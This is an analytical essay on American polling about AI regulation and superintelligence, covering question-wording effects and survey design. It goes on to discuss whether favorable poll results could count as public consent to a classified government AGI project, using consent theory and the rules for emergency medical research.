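Public First's 2024 survey suggests that many people have to guess when they answer questions about frontier AI. In the survey, 44% of Americans had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create superintelligence. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same survey that only 32% felt confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Many thought AI was good at math and bad at sounding sympathetic, which was almost the opposite of the truth at the time, according to Dupont and colleagues.

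People also disagreed about what human-level AI would be. About 28% thought that someone had already built an AI as smart as a human, and more than 40% thought that an AI would have to feel emotions to be that smart. If asked about a government project to build human-level AI, the first group might think of an improved chatbot and the second of a machine with feelings.

Americans have heard much more about AI since then. Narrative Strategies (2026) found in June 2026 that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, and another 36% had heard "some". The share who know what the companies are aiming for has probably risen too, though people can hear a lot about AI without learning this.

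People who don't know the facts can still have relevant opinions. Someone could learn from a questionnaire that companies are trying to build superintelligence and immediately object, for reasons they have held for years. But because they haven't yet heard any counterarguments, their opinion is more likely to change when a pollster presents one.

### Changing the alternative

The largest wording effects in recent AI polls come from changing the alternatives offered to respondents. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about three approaches to local data centers and three similar approaches to AI more powerful than today's, offering two at a time.

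| Choice offered | Ban | No AI-specific rules | Guardrails | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centers: ban or no rules | 57% | 21% | | 22% |
| Local data centers: ban or guardrails | 38% | | 47% | 15% |
| Local data centers: no rules or guardrails | | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| More powerful AI: ban or no rules | 63% | 17% | | 19% |
| More powerful AI: ban or guardrails | 21% | | 66% | 13% |
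| More powerful AI: no rules or guardrails | | 8% | 78% | 14% |

Support for banning local data centers fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. The drop was almost the same among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%). Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI varied even more, from 63% to 21%.

The answers are still consistent, because in both sets of questions voters as a group put guardrails first, a ban second and no rules last. The institute says it used split-sample experiments for several topics, but its published results mark the questions that only some respondents received, and the data center questions are not marked. So the same people probably saw all three pairs, and the change from 57% to 38% is best understood as a comparison of different policies.

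The results don't show which guardrails persuaded people, because the data center option combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. A voter who cared only about jobs could have chosen it just for the worker support.

Support for a government AGI project would probably also depend on the alternative offered. Many voters might prefer the project to a race between unregulated companies but would rather have regulated companies than either. A poll that compared the project only with the unregulated race would seem to show strong support for it.

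How a question describes a familiar object can affect the answers. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centers power the high-speed internet used for remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones. In that survey, 49% favored a new one in their community and 40% opposed it. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), a survey from June and July, 61% were opposed. The two surveys had different samples and dates, and opposition was growing, so the description probably explains only part of the gap.

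### Adding a cost

Fathom's survey tested how answers change when a question mentions the downsides of a popular policy. Forbes Tate Partners interviewed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, rated them again with downsides attached, and then chose between competing positions.

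Mentioning drawbacks hardly reduced support for the most popular principles. Fathom reports that 87% still considered accountability important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86% wanted verification even if it slowed innovation. Support for slowing AGI fell more, from 83% to 47% when the question added international coordination to manage the slowdown, and to 34% when coordination meant that the United States would give up some control over its own AI decisions.

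The fall from 47% to 34% could reflect ambivalence of the kind Zaller and Feldman describe, because "control" makes people think about sovereignty as well as safety. Alternatively, people who had assumed coordination had no downside for the United States may have changed their answer when they learned otherwise. In either case, the 83% isn't evidence of support for any particular way of slowing down.

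When Fathom made people choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Republicans were the only group that favored national control. Fathom's "super-users", frequent AI users who are slightly more likely to be Republican, young and male, were the most willing to give up governance for speed.

This makes Republicans the most natural supporters of a national project, but their answers also depend on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more Republicans supported shared international safety standards than opposed them. A person can want common standards without wanting other countries to have a say in American AGI. Fathom's question was also about who controls AI, so a Republican who chose national control might have meant control by American companies.

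Public First found that the usual preference for caution could reverse when the question said that caution might let other countries take the lead. In its 2024 survey, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier and develop powerful systems rapidly, while 35% preferred responsible development even if that let countries like China take the lead. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found a large majority for caution, but it had described caution as a way to keep dangerous tools from foreign adversaries, not as falling behind them. Public First's respondents also agreed about equally with arguments for each side, which suggests that many saw merit in both.

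### Asking the same question more neutrally

Pollsters less often keep the proposal the same and change only how they present it. In April 2023, soon after prominent technologists signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three ways. Support ranged from 58% to 61% and opposition from 19% to 23%. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, repeated the question that month and tried to remove cues that might push people towards yes. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave a figure of more than 1,000, and it added a short statement of the opposing view from other technology leaders.

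Support for a pause fell to 51% and opposition rose to 25%, while 20% were neutral and 4% said they didn't know. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, but their lead was 26 points instead of 35 or more.

Wording may explain only part of the 7-to-10-point fall, because the surveys also differed in their samples and methods of adjustment. One of YouGov's three versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60% were still in favor and 21% opposed. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 respondents from Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in research, and used a statistical model to estimate the views of all adults.

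Another comparison from early 2023 shows how much the description of AI and the answer options can affect results. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll that left out this description and offered more answer options, 48% did. The two polls were about three months apart.

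### Sponsors and the tendency to agree

Poll sponsors can affect the results without changing any answers, by choosing the questions, the alternatives and the headline. For example, two campaign groups surveyed voters about data centers in the same month. The AI Policy Institute, which wants safety rules for AI, found that such rules made data centers more popular. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, commissioned Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), which found voters "deeply receptive" to data centers that run on wind and solar power. Both findings may be true, but each sponsor tested its own cause, and neither result shows whether voters care more about AI rules, clean power or something neither group asked about.

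Headlines can also overstate poll results. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims majority support for regulated data centers, but the figure is 47%. It also states that more than 70% of each party would accept one, but that question offered only a choice between a regulated data center and an unregulated one. When voters could choose a ban, 54% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats supported the regulated data center, and 44% of Democrats supported the ban.

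Fathom has similar interests. It found that people trust independent experts most to govern AI, at 71%, and its press release, *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*, mentions that state lawmakers are considering bills on independent verification. Fathom takes no money from corporations, which removes one source of bias but not a preference for its own policies. Readers can guard against such bias by checking the exact questions and looking for agreement between sponsors who want different things. For example, both the AI Policy Institute and Newt Gingrich's allies found majorities for limits on AI.

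A separate problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. In a 1970s experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that most Americans in one random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while most in another agreed that social conditions are more to blame. People may agree to be polite or to finish sooner, or because a statement sounds reasonable until they hear its opposite.

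The AI Policy Institute's three most popular results all come from agree-or-disagree questions that gave no counterargument. In these, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should act on the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should have to show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it. In the same survey, oversight proposals presented with arguments on both sides drew between 59% and 71% support. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it, so people who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

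Some of that difference must come from the proposals themselves, since an off switch seems less burdensome than a government review. To measure the rest, the institute could give a random half of respondents the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such systems before they can show that they can control them. If 82% agreed with the original and 30% with the opposite, the true level of support would be between 70% and 82%.

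In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, though the overlap could also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say. Respondents evidently did not agree with everything, since only 39.7% agreed that AI will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

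### Giving people both sides first

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to reduce these problems by informing people before asking their opinion. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, rate how convincing they find the strongest arguments for and against it, and then say whether they favor it. Experts from both sides of the debate check the briefings and arguments in advance.

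*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) is based on a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, conducted from July 30 to August 7. The proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about matters such as health care, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that too much caution hurts innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

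At least 36% of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing, which could reflect open-mindedness or another form of acquiescence. Still, the arguments against regulation did not produce a majority against it. Opinions had also changed little since the program's previous survey in March 2024, when support for testing was 81%. Support for letting the government audit programs already in use was 77% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. The published comparison is between years, so it doesn't show how much the briefing changed people's opinions. Measuring that would require a randomly chosen group that answered without a briefing.

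Support for an international treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control fell more, from 81% to 74%. This was the proposal closest to a classified AGI project, because it concerned military AI and the arguments against it included the danger of giving enemies an advantage. People who had been briefed still favored the treaty by a wide margin, but opinion on AI and national security seems a little less settled than opinion on testing commercial software.

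Nobody has applied this method to a secret government AI project. A fair version would include the arguments that publishing the work would help foreign spies and that secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking whether the system was safe. It would show what people think after considering the question, which may be very different from their answers in an ordinary poll.

### An experiment on secrecy

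An experiment with two versions could test the effect of classification by itself. Two randomly assigned groups would read about the same federal project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One group would also read that the project is classified, so its methods, progress and results are secret by law. Both groups would say whether they support or oppose the project, with "no opinion" as a separate answer.

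The number of people needed depends on how small a fall in support the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is support for the project in the first group and p₂ is support when people know that it is classified. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For a fall from 50% to 45%, this gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

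That assumes a simple random sample. The summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had a design effect of 1.67, so a panel with the same design effect would need 1.67 times as many people.

| Fall in support | Per group, simple random sample | Per group, design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | about 380 | about 640 |
| 50% to 45% | about 1,560 | about 2,600 |
| 50% to 47% | about 4,350 | about 7,260 |

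A poll with 1,300 people in each group can measure a difference to within 5 points, but it has only about an even chance of detecting a real fall of 5 points. To be reasonably sure of finding a fall that small, pollsters need about twice as many people.

Answers from people with no real opinion would make the effect of secrecy harder to see. If 40% of respondents toss a coin in both groups, and support among people with real opinions falls from 50% to 40%, overall support would fall only from 50% to 44%. Random guessing would make secrecy look less important than it is to people who have thought about it, which is a good reason to offer "no opinion" and report how many choose it.

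The first group's answers are also ambiguous, because people who read nothing about secrecy may assume that a government AGI project would be secret anyway. If so, reading that the project would be classified might not lower support, even among people who dislike secrecy. Researchers could test this by telling a third group that the project would publish its methods and results. If support was higher in that group than in the other two, and equal in those two, people had already expected secrecy.

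Researchers could also give half of each group the Maryland-style arguments before the question. If support fell only among people who had read the arguments, that would mean ordinary polls underestimate how much secrecy could reduce support for a project once a public debate began.

### Whether stable majorities are real opinions

Defenders of the polls can reply that random answers could not produce the large majorities for regulation that pollsters keep getting. Random answers to a yes-or-no question split about evenly, so they pull a majority towards 50%. If 30 out of 100 people answer at random and 80 of the 100 say yes, about 15 of those 80 answered at random. The other 65 come from the 70 people with real opinions, so about 93% of that group said yes. On this view, the majorities for regulation would be even larger without the random answers.

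The argument works only if people without an opinion guess at random. If they are all drawn to the same word, such as "safety", their answers will inflate the majority, and every pollster who uses that word will get the same inflated result. The best evidence against this comes from questions that don't use that word. When Annenberg asked a plainly worded question in the spring and summer of 2026, about two-thirds wanted more regulation both times. The share expecting AI to harm the country was also steady, at 42% and then 39%, while opposition to local data centers rose sharply. The survey could evidently detect changes in opinion, so an insensitive method doesn't explain the steady results.

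Different pollsters also find majority support, though they differ on its size. Gallup found majorities for government regulation, independent expert testing and cooperation with other countries. Early in the debate, a Harris-MITRE poll found 82% support for government regulation of AI. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities asked very similar questions about an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and found 55% and 70% in favor. Even on ownership, Fathom found 71% support for a fund that shares AI-generated wealth with the public, close to the 69% Verasight found for the stock proposal. Naming Sanders as the stock proposal's sponsor reduced Republican support for it.

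The AI Policy Institute's check on its own methods is less useful. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were similar. This is evidence that its sample was sound, but a leading question would skew the answers in both surveys.

The reply is convincing for regulation but weak on who should run the systems, where answers differ from one poll to the next. When Fathom asked whom people trusted to govern AI, tech companies got 61% and federal agencies 51%, yet most adults told Quinnipiac later that year that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In December 2025, Fox News reported in a headline about its own poll that voters say to go slow on AI but don't know who should steer, and "none of the above" was the top answer in RAND's survey. This pattern fits Converse's account, because a general wish is often firmer than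 a view about which institution should carry it out.

There are no repeated poll results on secrecy, so it is unknown whether those answers are stable. A pollster could test this by asking the same people the same question about a classified project twice, a few months apart. The share who gave the same answer both times would show how much of the first result was real opinion. The test would have to follow individuals, as Annenberg did in 2026, because the total can stay steady while people switch in both directions.

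## Whether a survey result can count as consent

Suppose a careful pollster described a classified AGI project, gave people the arguments on both sides, and found 60% in favor in two polls taken months apart. Advocates would probably claim that the public had consented to the project. A critic could accept the numbers and still object that approving of a project is different from consenting to it.

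The title of Sargent and colleagues' RAND study, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, echoes the Declaration of Independence. The abstract claims less, presenting the results as evidence about the "perceived legitimacy" of different ways to govern AI. Such evidence leaves open which institutions have normative legitimacy, the actual right to decide. On the traditional account that Song describes in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a state with that right may enforce its laws, and its citizens have a matching duty to obey.

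Philosophers disagree about what gives an authority the right to rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses five accounts. Under one, an authority is legitimate to the extent that it gets people to do what they already had a duty to do, regardless of what they tell pollsters. Under another, the consent theory, an authority is legitimate only if the people subject to it have consented. A favorable poll could establish normative legitimacy by itself only if the consent theory were right and answering a survey were a way of consenting.

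### The conditions of consent

*Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, by the philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), defines consent in the strict sense as an act that gives someone a right to do something they otherwise couldn't rightfully do, and that commits you not to interfere. For example, you consent in this sense when you let a friend manage your money. Simmons separates this act from the attitude of approval, which people also call "consent". A neighbor who would happily lend you his car has the attitude, but he hasn't yet given you the right to take the car.

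Four conditions for consent matter most for a secret project. The person has to know what is proposed, be able to refuse, speak for themselves and be able to withdraw. The first three are central to political theories of consent. Simmons requires people to consent knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily, and consent theorists hold that nobody can bind another person to a government. The right to withdraw comes mainly from medical ethics. John Locke, whose 17th-century *Two Treatises of Government* is the classic statement of consent theory, thought that people who expressly joined a commonwealth were bound to it for good. But for a project that could run for years and change its aims, the medical rule seems the better guide.

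People can consent by staying silent. In Simmons's example, the chairman of a company board proposes moving a meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed, because they knew that he was asking, how to object and how long they had, and because objecting was easy and would have done them little harm. If they had to cut off an arm to object, their silence would not have been consent. Officials who ran a hidden AGI project could not cite the lack of public protest as consent, since the public would not know there was anything to protest.

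Locke applied the idea of silent consent much more broadly, holding that anyone who owned land in a country, lodged there or merely traveled on its highways had tacitly consented to its government. Simmons replies that Locke confused agreeing to an arrangement with benefiting from it. Benefits might create duties of fairness or gratitude, but those duties would not rest on consent. An AGI project might likewise protect Americans or make them richer without their having agreed to it.

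### A favorable poll against each condition

To consent to a proposal, respondents would have to understand it and know what their answer does. They usually read a sentence or two about the proposal, though pollsters can partly fix this with briefings like those of the Program for Public Consultation. But respondents think they are giving a researcher their opinion, and nobody tells them that a "yes" will give the government a permission it lacked. If that were true and the pollster told them so, the survey would be a vote.

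Simmons describes acts that "imply consent" without being consent. One kind shows that the person would have agreed if asked, and a good poll could show this about a large part of the public. But the poll would not replace asking for their consent, just as a surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

Refusing is easy in a survey, but someone who answers "oppose" has to live with the project just as someone who answers "support" does. David Hume similarly objected to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared a poor peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who must obey the captain or jump into the sea. Simmons doubts that staying would be a sign of consent even if a country formally offered each young adult the choice to stay or leave, as Socrates imagines the laws of Athens doing. Most people who left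 would lose their home, family and friends. A person who objected to AGI could not escape it by emigrating, since its effects would probably reach every country.

Survey respondents speak for themselves, but they are a tiny share of the public. Annenberg's survey of 1,330 people, for example, included about one in 200,000 American adults. Random selection lets statisticians estimate what the other adults would say, but those adults have not said it.

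Locke let a majority decide for everyone, but only after each member had agreed to join a community that made decisions that way. Simmons thinks Locke probably meant this to apply only to the founders' choice of a government. Nobody has agreed in this way to follow the results of opinion polls.

A deliberative poll, in which a random sample studies and discusses a question before answering, comes closer to consent than an ordinary survey does. Some political theorists argue that its result can serve as a proxy for the informed consent of all citizens. But the result is a prediction of what other citizens would decide. Unlike a shareholder who appoints a proxy to vote, those citizens did not appoint the sample to decide for them.

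A respondent who has second thoughts can change their answer only if a pollster contacts them again, which is unlikely. The public as a whole could withdraw its support between one survey and the next, and officials could see this in the results, but they would have no duty to act on it. Once a project had succeeded, withdrawal might be impossible anyway, because the staff would still know how to build the system even if officials cancelled the laboratory's funding.

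A defender of a national project might object that these conditions are too strict. Simmons himself thinks that very few people in modern states have consented to their governments, expressly or tacitly. If Americans haven't consented to the highway system or the nuclear arsenal, an AGI project would be no worse in this respect. This is a fair objection to treating consent as something a project either has or lacks, but the conditions are still useful for comparing ways of asking the public. People who know what officials are doing and can still stop it have more say than people who know little and can't, even if neither group has fully consented.

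### What classification withholds

Classification makes the first condition much harder to meet. A pollster can't fully describe a classified project without revealing the secret, and a vague description would show only what people think of that description. If officials knew of a serious fault in an early version of the system, but the survey said only that safety testing was under way, a majority in favor would be approving the project as they understood it, without that fault.

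Volunteers can agree to take experimental drugs whose effects nobody can fully predict, and their consent counts because the researchers tell them what is known and what isn't. Much about AGI would be uncertain in the same way, even to the people building it. But when information about it is classified, officials also know more than survey respondents do, and the respondents cannot tell how much more.

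It would also be hard to check whether the briefing given to respondents was fair. Critics review the Program for Public Consultation's briefings in advance, but here they would need security clearances to do so. The law could also stop them from explaining why they thought a briefing was misleading, which would leave approval of the wording to the officials who wanted a "yes".

### Agreeing to a procedure

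The most promising reply is that people can knowingly agree to a procedure whose details stay hidden. A patient in a blinded drug trial agrees that the researchers will not tell her whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. She knows that they are keeping a secret, why, and when they will reveal it, and hardly anyone thinks the secrecy invalidates her consent. Simmons's account of consent as permission fits this case well, since a person can authorize decisions that she may never hear about, as when she lets a friend manage her money.

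The political theorist Dennis Thompson applied a similar idea to government in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He argued that some of the best reasons for secrecy are the same democratic reasons that support openness. The public may want a policy that works only in secret, and a ban on secrecy would then defeat the public's choice. According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, he considered two justifications, that the secrecy is necessary and that it meets a standard of "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Under this standard, officials can hide particular facts as long as the public can openly debate what they may hide and why.

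The result of a survey about a classified AGI project could count as consent only if the pollster told respondents that the project exists, what it is for, what its risks are and who oversees it.

People can consent to a secret only if they know officials are keeping it. In *Deep Secrecy*, the law professor David Pozen (2010) calls a secret "deep" when a small group of officials conceals that it is hiding anything, and "shallow" when the public knows that officials are withholding particular information. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A deep secret rules out second-order publicity. To reduce the harm, Pozen suggests general rather than specific disclosure, according to *What is deep secrecy* (2010). Officials might announce, for example, that the government runs some secret AI programs. Public acceptance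 of that would be weak evidence of consent to an AGI project, because people who accept a general category of secrets may not accept every secret in it, just as someone who accepts secret weapons programs may be thinking only of aircraft.

A survey result can count as consent only if the purpose respondents approved was specific enough to exclude something. "National security" could cover defending computer networks, spying on Americans or building a system that outperforms every human strategist. Respondents would need to know whether the goal was AGI or superintelligence, what the government intended to do with it, and whether officials would have to ask again before changing the goal. Even then, there may be some purposes that people cannot consent to. Locke thought that people could not place themselves under another person's "absolute, arbitrary power" because they do not have such power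 over their own lives to give away. Critics who fear that a secret AGI would give a president unchecked control could use his argument to claim that even a fully informed majority could not authorize the project.

Describing the risks is the hardest part, because the most important ones may be technical findings. A pollster could describe the kinds of harm that experts fear, and how much they disagree, without revealing how the system works. The government could also publish in advance the test results that would make it stop development. Respondents would then be agreeing to a limit, but they would have to trust officials to report honestly when the system reached it. If the limit were secret, they would be agreeing only to trust the officials.

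This makes the overseers essential to the procedure. Besides knowing that oversight exists, people would have to know who the overseers are, what they may see, whether they can stop the project and how the public would find out if officials ignored them. The rules can also change in secret. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* recounts that in June 2004 the Washington Post revealed a Justice Department memorandum which concluded that the laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected members of Al Qaeda or the Taliban. Anyone who had accepted secret interrogations because the law banned torture was relying on a ban that the government no longer thought applied. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon writes that shallow secrets can hide illegal conduct too, so announcing a program's existence does not ensure that its staff obey the law.

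Deeks (2020) is more optimistic about decisions made in secret. She argues that officials who must write down their reasons, even in secret, make better decisions and strengthen their legitimacy, because they have to consider future administrations, foreign allies and a public that might one day read them. That is a good reason to require written justifications inside a classified project, but it doesn't help with consent, since the public would not see those justifications when it was asked to agree. *Secret Law* (2018) takes a middle position, that secret law threatens accountability and liberty but some secret laws are much worse than others, depending on their features. By that approach, a secret technical standard might be acceptable when a secret rule about who can shut the project down would not.

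A survey could therefore meet the knowledge condition for consent to a procedure if the government had acknowledged the project and published its limits. The pollster could check respondents' understanding by asking them afterwards who could stop the project and what they would not learn about it. If the pollster reported only the answers of people who had understood, the sample would no longer be random and would probably be better educated than the public. Even respondents who understood everything would only be expressing an opinion, which is not the same as consenting.

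### Agreement that people would have given

Some theorists would not require actual agreement. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *Obligation and Consent* (1966) describes a doctrine of "hypothetical consent", in which people's obligations depend on whether "the government is such that you ought to consent to it". This doctrine could be used to justify a secret project, since a government can deserve consent without disclosing anything. But only the officials running the project would have the facts needed to judge whether it deserves consent.

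Jean Hampton objects that hypothetical consent leads back to Plato's idea of rule by specially wise and virtuous people. Lewis argues in *On Using the Concept of Hypothetical Consent* that the doctrine has little force as a basis for obligation, and he reformulates it to protect the right of actual citizens to dissent. In his version, a government has to take account of what its citizens actually want. Polls would clearly be information that officials must consider, but considering what people want is different from having their permission.

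### Research on patients who cannot consent

American rules for emergency research show how this can work in practice. Patients with a severe head injury or a stopped heart may need treatment within minutes, and doctors can't test new treatments for them if every patient must agree first. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" to individual consent (FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996)). The exception is in section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*).

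An institutional review board, the committee that must approve research on people, can waive consent only if it finds that all these things are true:

- The patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
- The patients can't consent because of their condition, there is no time to reach someone who could legally consent for them, and researchers could not have identified them beforehand.
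- The research could directly benefit the patients themselves, and animal studies or similar evidence support this.
- The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.

The researchers must also try to reach a legal representative or relative in the time available. They must consult the communities where the study will take place and from which its patients will come, tell them about the plans, risks and expected benefits before the study starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must tell patients or their representatives about the study as soon as possible, and either can end the patient's participation at any time without penalty.

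FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), its guidance for researchers and review boards, lists surveys as one way to consult a community, along with public meetings, call-in radio and television shows, interactive websites and focus groups. It recommends using several methods because consultation is meant to be a two-way discussion. The review board must consider the results before deciding whether to approve the study. FDA warns that if few people come to a meeting, the board should not assume that nobody objects and may need to seek more opinions. Pollsters could likewise avoid treating a large "no opinion" share as a lack of objection, and seek more opinions.

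According to the guidance, "Community consultation is not the same as community consent." A community's leaders can't agree on behalf of its members, and the people who come to a meeting may never become patients in the study. Consultation lets people in a similar position hear about the study and object, which helps the board make a better decision, but the board remains responsible for that decision. If a religious group objects, the board can exclude its members from the study. If a community objects strenuously, the board may decide that the study should not take place there. The board may also approve a study over some people's objections, but it must record its reasons. FDA doesn't require researchers to offer a way to opt out in advance, such as a wallet card or medical bracelet, but it encourages them to help people avoid research they would object to.

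Researchers may not promote the experimental treatment as safe or effective during the consultation. By the same standard, a government survey could not tell respondents that the AGI would be safe. FDA also says that informing elected officials is not enough to count as consulting the community.

The table compares the main protections with what a classified AGI project could offer.

| Protection in emergency research | Could a classified AGI project provide it? |
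|---|---|
| Consulting affected people before approval | Yes, in general terms, if the government acknowledged the project |
| Disclosing plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | Partly, leaving out whatever officials classified |
| Disclosing the results, which FDA recommends doing within a year | Only after declassification, possibly decades later |
| Monitoring by an independent committee | Yes, if its members had clearances and real independence |
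| Telling each person affected, who can then leave | The government could tell people, but they could not leave |

Even when American rules let researchers act without a person's consent, the researchers must first tell the public what they plan to do and that they will not ask for consent. A project whose existence is secret does not meet that standard.

The analogy to emergency medical research without consent also fails in several ways, and not all of them favor the critics. The patients in such research are unconscious, while the public is awake and can be asked. Advocates of secrecy could reply that asking would alert China, so they could not practicably carry out the project without a waiver, but then the government's own need for secrecy would be preventing consent. The patients must also already be in danger and stand to benefit personally. Advocates might argue that Americans are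 in danger from a Chinese AGI and would benefit from building AGI first, but medical researchers must support such claims with preclinical evidence, and nobody has anything comparable for AGI.

The difference that helps advocates is that patients normally control what happens to their own bodies, so each one can refuse, whereas no citizen has a personal veto over the defense budget. A government that needed everyone's consent for every program could not function. The rules for emergency research are a good guide to what a government should disclose and who should check its claims, but they give little support to the idea that each citizen must agree.

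### Authorization through elections and Congress

If elections already authorize secret decisions, a classified project does not need a survey, because Congress votes the money and its committees oversee the work. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that laws should normally be public, but he accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details when it paid for research into a new military weapon, though he regretted this.

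*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects secret uses of power to the "content-independent character" of political authority. A court order, for example, binds people because a court issued it, whether or not they agree with it. If an elected government's decisions have authority in this way, citizens may not need to know what each decision contains.

Political theorists also disagree about whether voting is a form of consent. John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons disagrees, because most people register and vote without thinking of it as consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, replies on Locke's behalf that express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote, rather than from voting itself. Elections can be defended without settling this dispute, because voting could give officials authority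 by treating citizens as equals or allowing them to remove bad leaders, even if no voter consents to anything.

Secrecy weakens those reasons too. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections are an effective check only if voters have the information to judge officials' performance. Elections also combine hundreds of issues in one choice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its proposal for a Manhattan Project-style AI program two weeks after the 2024 presidential election, so nobody could have voted for or against it that year.

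Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that appeals to necessity don't make executive secrecy legitimate, even if the secrecy turns out to be justified in other ways. Someone could think the president was right to hide a project but had no authority to do so.

The strength of the argument from elections depends on what Congress has done. If it passed a public law that created the project, stated its purpose and limited what officials could classify, voters could punish or reward the members who supported it. *Secrecy and Separated Powers* explains that even a reluctant president should respect such a law because Congress makes it through the public debate that the Constitution generally demands. If the money were hidden in a classified part of the budget, a few committee members would know and could object in private, but their voters could not judge what they had done. If a president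 began the project under existing powers without telling Congress, elections would have authorized the president but very little about the project.

A public law would be better evidence of authorization than any poll, because the people making the decision could be held responsible for it. But Congress sometimes passes unpopular laws, so a law would not show that the public agreed. If polls showed opposition, a government with such a law could still reasonably proceed, but not claim public support.

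### Whether polls refute better than they confirm

A poll may therefore be more useful for disproving a claim of public support than for proving consent. If advocates claimed that most Americans supported a classified AGI project, fair surveys finding 35% in favor would disprove the claim. Fair surveys finding 65% in favor would confirm it, but advocates would still have to show that this support was consent.

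A survey can show that a project lacks public consent but can't establish that consent exists, because consent has conditions beyond majority support that a high number can't satisfy. The statistics work in both directions, though. With Annenberg's margin of error of 3.5 points, a result of 45% is enough to rule out majority support for the project, and a result of 55% is enough to establish it.

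Critics of this argument can object that ignorance affects both sides: if a "yes" from someone who has never thought about a classified project is a non-attitude, so is a "no". The objection holds against claims that the public opposes the project. But a critic who only wants to refute a claim of majority support doesn't need undecided people to be opposed, because they don't count as supporters either way. If 40% supported the project, 30% opposed it and 30% had no opinion, nobody could say that the public had rejected it or that most people supported it. In the RAND survey, too few respondents named the U.S. government as the operator they trusted most for it to be most Americans' first choice.

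Another objection is that an unfavorable poll doesn't refute consent. Simmons points out that people are bound by an agreement they made even if they now dislike it. If the public had authorized the project through elections, disapproval in a survey would not cancel that authorization. The objection is correct, so an unfavorable poll can refute only claims about what people want.

Opponents can also write misleading questions. A poll that asked about "secret government superintelligence" without mentioning a rival would probably find little support, so the result would be weak evidence against public consent. The test should be whether support stays below half when advocates write the question or when it includes their best arguments. Even then, the result would describe opinion only at the time of the survey.

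The deepest disagreement is about what should happen when the public has not agreed. A doctor must respect a patient's refusal of treatment, even if the patient has a bad reason or none. Critics of a national project apply the same rule to the public, as do the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, who make "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban they call for. Advocates can reply that the public never agreed to private companies building AGI either, so leaving things as they are also imposes a risk without consent. A poll that asked the same people about a government project and about private companies could show which they disliked less, but preferring one unwanted risk to another would not be consent to either.
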